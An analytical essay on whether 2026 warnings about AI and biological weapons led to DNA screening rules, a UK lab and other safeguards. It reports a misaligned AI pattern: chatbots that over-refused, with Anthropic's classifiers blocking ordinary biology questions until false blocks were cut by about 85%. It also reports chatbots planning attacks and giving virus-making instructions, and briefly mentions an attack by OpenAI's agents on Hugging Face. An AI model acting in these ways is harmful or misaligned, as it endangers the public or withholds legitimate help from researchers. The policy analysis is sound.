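Parliament might ignore even a statement as careful as the researcher's. In 2026, much better-known people warned the public about AI and biological weapons, and governments and AI companies later took several protective steps. But officials had begun work on some of those steps long before the warnings, and private briefings or frightening incidents may have prompted the others. Unless the people who made a decision have explained it, the best clue to its cause is usually when the work started.

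### What The New York Times printed and left out

Scientists who test chatbots for AI companies gave The New York Times more than a dozen of their conversations with the chatbots. The Times published Dance's investigation on 29 April 2026, and The Star reprinted it as *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who had worked on pandemic response in the Biden White House, told the paper that a chatbot had planned an attack for him in the summer of 2025, answering questions he hadn't thought to ask. He asked the paper to withhold the pathogen's name and other specifics in case they inspired someone. He declined to name the chatbot because he had a confidentiality agreement with its maker. Withholding the chatbot's name protects the company at least as much as the public, since customers and regulators can't tell which product he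 meant.

The paper was more open about Kevin Esvelt's conversations. It named the chatbots, described the general subject of several answers and quoted a few phrases. Esvelt and other scientists worried about guiding attackers, but hoped that publicity would push companies to make their products safer. Some of the descriptions were still specific enough to be idea hazards. The descriptions probably convinced few sceptics, because nobody had checked what a search engine would have found.

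The Times showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One found some suggestions creative and realistic, and another thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan. A third doubted that an amateur could build a virus but worried about experienced people using AI. These opinions fit the view that people with training gain more from chatbots than beginners do, but the experts were judging documents, as the graders did in the early planning studies.

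### What the companies said and what they changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the conversations lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. Google added that its biologists had found the information in Esvelt's chats to be public and harmless. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act.

Sanderford's point is fair, and the laboratory trials give it some support. The reply that the information was already public is weaker, because putting scattered facts together can help an attacker. The companies could have settled the matter by publishing a comparison with people who used only the internet, but as far as the article shows, none did.

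Google also said that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions, including one that had produced 8,000 words of instructions for making a virus. A company can sensibly block an answer it considers harmless, just in case. Google had made this change by the time the article came out, so publication can't have caused it. The reporter's questions might have prompted it, or Google might have planned it anyway.

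There is clearer evidence that private warnings have led to protection. Relman said the company he tested for added some safeguards afterwards, though he thought they were inadequate. Esvelt said Anthropic changed Claude to refuse to discuss one agricultural threat, although the Times found the fix incomplete. Esvelt, who has advised Anthropic and OpenAI, believes companies can't fix a problem unless an expert has warned them about it. That is a good argument for hiring expert testers, but it doesn't show that the testers need to make their warnings public.

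The complaint with the most visible result in 2026 led to looser safeguards. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked many ordinary biology questions, and researchers objected. In August, the company cut those false blocks by about 85%, according to Hindustan Times. Scientists whose work is blocked complain at once and can show what went wrong, but nobody can point to an attack that a safeguard prevented.

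### The company heads' letter

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter on 3 June 2026, along with Nobel laureates, security specialists and executives of companies that make DNA. Two American think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter. The signatories asked Congress to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, check their customers and keep records that investigators could use to trace a threat. The full text is in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

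The warning was unusually restrained. It contained no chatbot answers and named no pathogen. The signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and argued that screening made sense whatever one thought of AI. They saw a real possibility that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode. *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) presented this possibility in its headline as a warning that AI was already "making it too easy" to create such weapons.

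The request also suited the people making it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* points out that DNA companies bear most of the cost of screening and AI developers bear hardly any. Many DNA companies want the rule too. Jason Gammack, who runs one, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive and slows some orders, and that a competitor that skips it may win the customer. These interests don't make screening a bad idea, but they do make the letter weaker evidence of the AI companies' concern than a promise to restrict their own products would be.

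Congress hasn't passed the law that the letter's signatories wanted within the current session. On 29 January, more than four months before the letter, Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to make screening mandatory, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The bill hadn't advanced by October, and NTI's biosecurity staff now aim for a law early in the next Congress.

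### The American rules on synthetic DNA

Five months after the letter, on 5 November 2026, the White House issued a DNA screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

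At first sight, this looks like a success for the letter. The sequence of events suggests otherwise.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Scientists make poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and private groups begin work on preventing misuse |
| 2009 | DNA companies form a consortium for voluntary screening |
| 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI calls for stronger biological safeguards |
| April 2024 | The White House publishes a screening framework |
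| May 2025 | President Trump orders officials to revise or replace the framework, and they have until August |
| January 2026 | Cotton introduces his bill |
| April 2026 | The New York Times publishes its investigation |
| June 2026 | The company heads publish their letter |
| November 2026 | The White House issues the new policy |

Work on the policy began before the warnings of 2026, so they can't explain why it exists. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), from the White House science office, already tried to get DNA companies to screen their orders. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page on a government health site, traces the framework's replacement to Trump's order of 5 May 2025. In August 2026 a White House official said the administration had been developing policy for more than a year.

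The policy came 15 months late, so the warnings may have affected its timing. But if a policy that overdue had a 10% chance of appearing in any given month, regardless of public warnings, it would still have had about a 41% chance of appearing within five months of the letter. Warnings were also so frequent in 2026 that almost any measure would have followed one fairly closely.

In the same months, OpenAI gave the White House and half a dozen agencies a series of private briefings on biological risks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). Officials had also become more willing to oversee AI after new models proved able to hack into computer networks. ChinaTalk gives some of the credit to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because it made the risks of advanced AI seem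 less theoretical. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes the momentum for screening to security concerns in both parties, industry support and biosecurity incidents. The letter probably contributed to the industry support by showing officials that many of the companies that would have to pay for screening wanted the rule.

The poliovirus work of 2002 has a better claim to have led to protection. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American screening as a series of reactions that began after that work. This public demonstration of what was possible prompted people to build a defence, but the government took 24 years to tie screening to penalties, and the rule still covers only part of the market.

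Rocco Casagrande's closed briefing with his box of test tubes might also have contributed to Biden's order. *How to solve AI biosecurity* dates the briefing to spring 2023, some months before the order, but the timing doesn't show that the briefing led to it.

The policy still lets privately funded laboratories and companies buy from suppliers that don't screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes three American specialists who welcomed the policy with reservations. Esvelt found some of its key wording vague. Drew Endy of Stanford called verified screening real progress but wasn't sure that NIST would get the money to do the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that synthesis is only one route to a dangerous pathogen, and that the policy applies only in the United States. According to ChinaTalk, about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers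 are in China.

### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced a £165 million programme on AI and biosecurity. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that £100 million will pay for a new laboratory and £65 million for disease surveillance and treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised the laboratory up to a further £200 million, mostly as credit for using their models.

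That makes the companies' contribution look larger than the government's. But a credit is worth its face value to a laboratory only if the laboratory would otherwise have bought the service, and providing the service probably costs the company less than the credit's face value. The arrangement also gives two companies that have warned about the danger a prominent role in defending against it.

No minister appears to have said that a particular warning prompted the spending on the UK biosecurity lab, which might otherwise seem the best example of a warning that worked. Public concern presumably made the spending easier to defend. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* mentions public warnings by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in its account of the announcement. But their companies were also partners in the project, and must have discussed it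 with officials before the announcement. The government describes the lab as an extension of an existing Biological Security Strategy, in a text reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, sees it as part of a wider policy of setting up AI institutions outside government departments to keep Britain influential.

### The White House's biosecurity staff

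The decline in White House biosecurity staff suggests that public warnings do not reliably lead to protection. By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security. The Philadelphia Inquirer, carrying a Washington Post report from August 2026, describes how that team shrank after Trump returned to office, until at times nobody there worked solely on biosecurity. The people who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little expertise in the subject.

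The rebuilding has been modest. The pandemic preparedness office had 15 employees in 2024 and two in 2026, according to SEJ's *White House’s Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). The administration was also reportedly starting an initiative that would involve its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. The pandemic office came back because of Ebola, and fears about hacking seem to have contributed to the renewed interest in AI, so public warnings about biology do not deserve much of the credit for either.

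The cuts make it harder for any warning to work. The former officials said that specialist staff had coordinated the agencies and advised senior leaders on the science. With so few of them left, a minister may have no adviser who asks good questions. But the cuts don't prove that the warnings failed, because the administration was shrinking much of the government at the time and staff numbers might have fallen further without the warnings.

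### What the measures would stop

A strategy RAND published in August 2026 helps show what each of these steps could do. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) reports that the strategy contains nine measures, and that its lead author, Steph Guerra, thinks most dangerous thresholds haven't yet been crossed. RAND argues that no single safeguard can stop every kind of attacker, so governments and companies need several that support each other. The measures fall into four layers, shown here with examples from 2026.

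| RAND's layer | Example | What it could stop | Who might be unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to dangerous information and tools | Biology safeguards on chatbots | Someone who needs help with planning or troubleshooting | Experts, and users of unprotected open models |
| Screen materials | The American DNA policy | Someone trying to order a dangerous sequence | A state with its own supplies |
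| Detect misuse | Reports of flagged orders, and AI companies' monitoring of accounts | A project that is already under way | Anyone whose work looks like ordinary science |
| Deter and respond | Britain's lab, vaccines and hospital planning | Many of the deaths, if not the attack | Victims of a weapon that the defences don't cover |

If each of the four layers independently stopped half of all attempts, together they would stop about 94%, since only one attempt in 16 would get past them all. Real layers aren't independent, because a capable state that doesn't need outside help might avoid both of the first two. Detection and response matter most against such an attacker, which supports spending on vaccines and surveillance. These also help against natural outbreaks and don't require anyone to guess a scientist's intentions.

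Screening works better when attackers don't know which suppliers do it. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If both targets were met, a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen supplier would have about a 72% chance of being caught. But an attacker who knew which suppliers didn't screen could avoid that risk by ordering from one of them. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, therefore want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers are lax. A campaigner who published a list of those suppliers might shame some of them into screening, but would also show attackers where to order.

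### The cost to ordinary research

Safeguards adopted after a public warning can also obstruct scientists who have done nothing wrong. The 85% cut in Fable 5's false blocks shows that most of this obstruction was avoidable. Anthropic says it wanted to give medical researchers more access, so it evidently thought the original restrictions were hindering them.

The DNA policy could create similar problems. Esvelt supports it but expects it to create an enormous amount of extra work for institutions' biosafety officers. NTI notes that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, and that offenders can lose federal funding for up to five years. These penalties give suppliers and universities good reason to comply, but they may also lead cautious administrators to delay harmless work.

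Some researchers have made the same complaint about another American policy from 2026, on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. They think it is so vague that it could impede legitimate work. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, said the policy would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for assessing risks, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The argument over the origins of COVID-19 did more to prompt this policy than AI did, but the same laboratories have to comply with both policies.

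These drawbacks are more a reason to design safeguards well and drop the ones that don't work than a reason to keep quiet about the risk. DNA companies already screen orders voluntarily, and their customers still get what they ordered. It is much harder to justify a chatbot refusing to discuss biology at all.

### Repeated alarms and agreed triggers

Officials who hear the same warning every few months may stop listening. Suppose a minister receives ten alarming reports a year, and one in a hundred requires urgent action. A minister who ignored them all would seem right for about ten years on average, and then make a terrible mistake. Esvelt has been warning lawmakers for years, and the catastrophe he warns of hasn't happened.

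There is little direct evidence that this has dulled attention to AI and biology. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. Specialists, at least, still take the subject seriously. But a survey can't show whether they would notice if the next warning were different from the last.

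In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026), who held that post under Biden, proposes deciding in advance what signal should trigger action. He describes an alert in 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. The national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi told him to wait, because officials had already agreed that the signal for action would be sustained spread between people. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years and found no unusual rise in cases. Because they had agreed on the trigger beforehand, they neither dismissed the report nor overreacted to it.

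He thinks nobody has done this for AI and biology, so people announce that a line has been crossed and nothing follows. He suggests three triggers:

| Warning sign | What Panjabi wants done |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert | Independent evaluators test models before release |
| Someone orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence or runs it through an automated laboratory | Developers add watermarks and tracing to biological design tools |
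| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Governments expand screening at DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop machines |

A chatbot that answers a dangerous question wouldn't set off any of these. By Panjabi's standard, the conversations in The New York Times were therefore a reason to investigate but not to take emergency action. Active Site's trial wouldn't clearly have justified emergency action either, since beginners with AI completed the core tasks no more often than those without it.

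The plan needs more work. A government would have to take most of the actions beforehand to notice the warning sign. For instance, officials can't easily recognise an AI-generated sequence in an order if nobody has built a way to trace it. In the Cambodian case, by contrast, the trigger would have released billions of dollars for vaccines and treatments. Panjabi also gives no figures for a "substantial" reduction in hands-on experience, so two officials could read the same trial and disagree about whether it counted.

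A trigger does little to commit anyone who can redefine it alone, as Anthropic's rewording of its threshold for novel weapons showed. A legislature could instead set the measure in advance and let an independent body decide whether a result meets it.

Suppose the minister had made a commitment before the researcher began. If an independently checked study found that AI at least doubled beginners' success at this kind of task, the minister would pay for a second trial and require tests of other agents. Her result, 34 successes against 12, would have met that condition. The minister's adviser could still have questioned her methods, but he couldn't have dismissed her letter for sounding like all the others.
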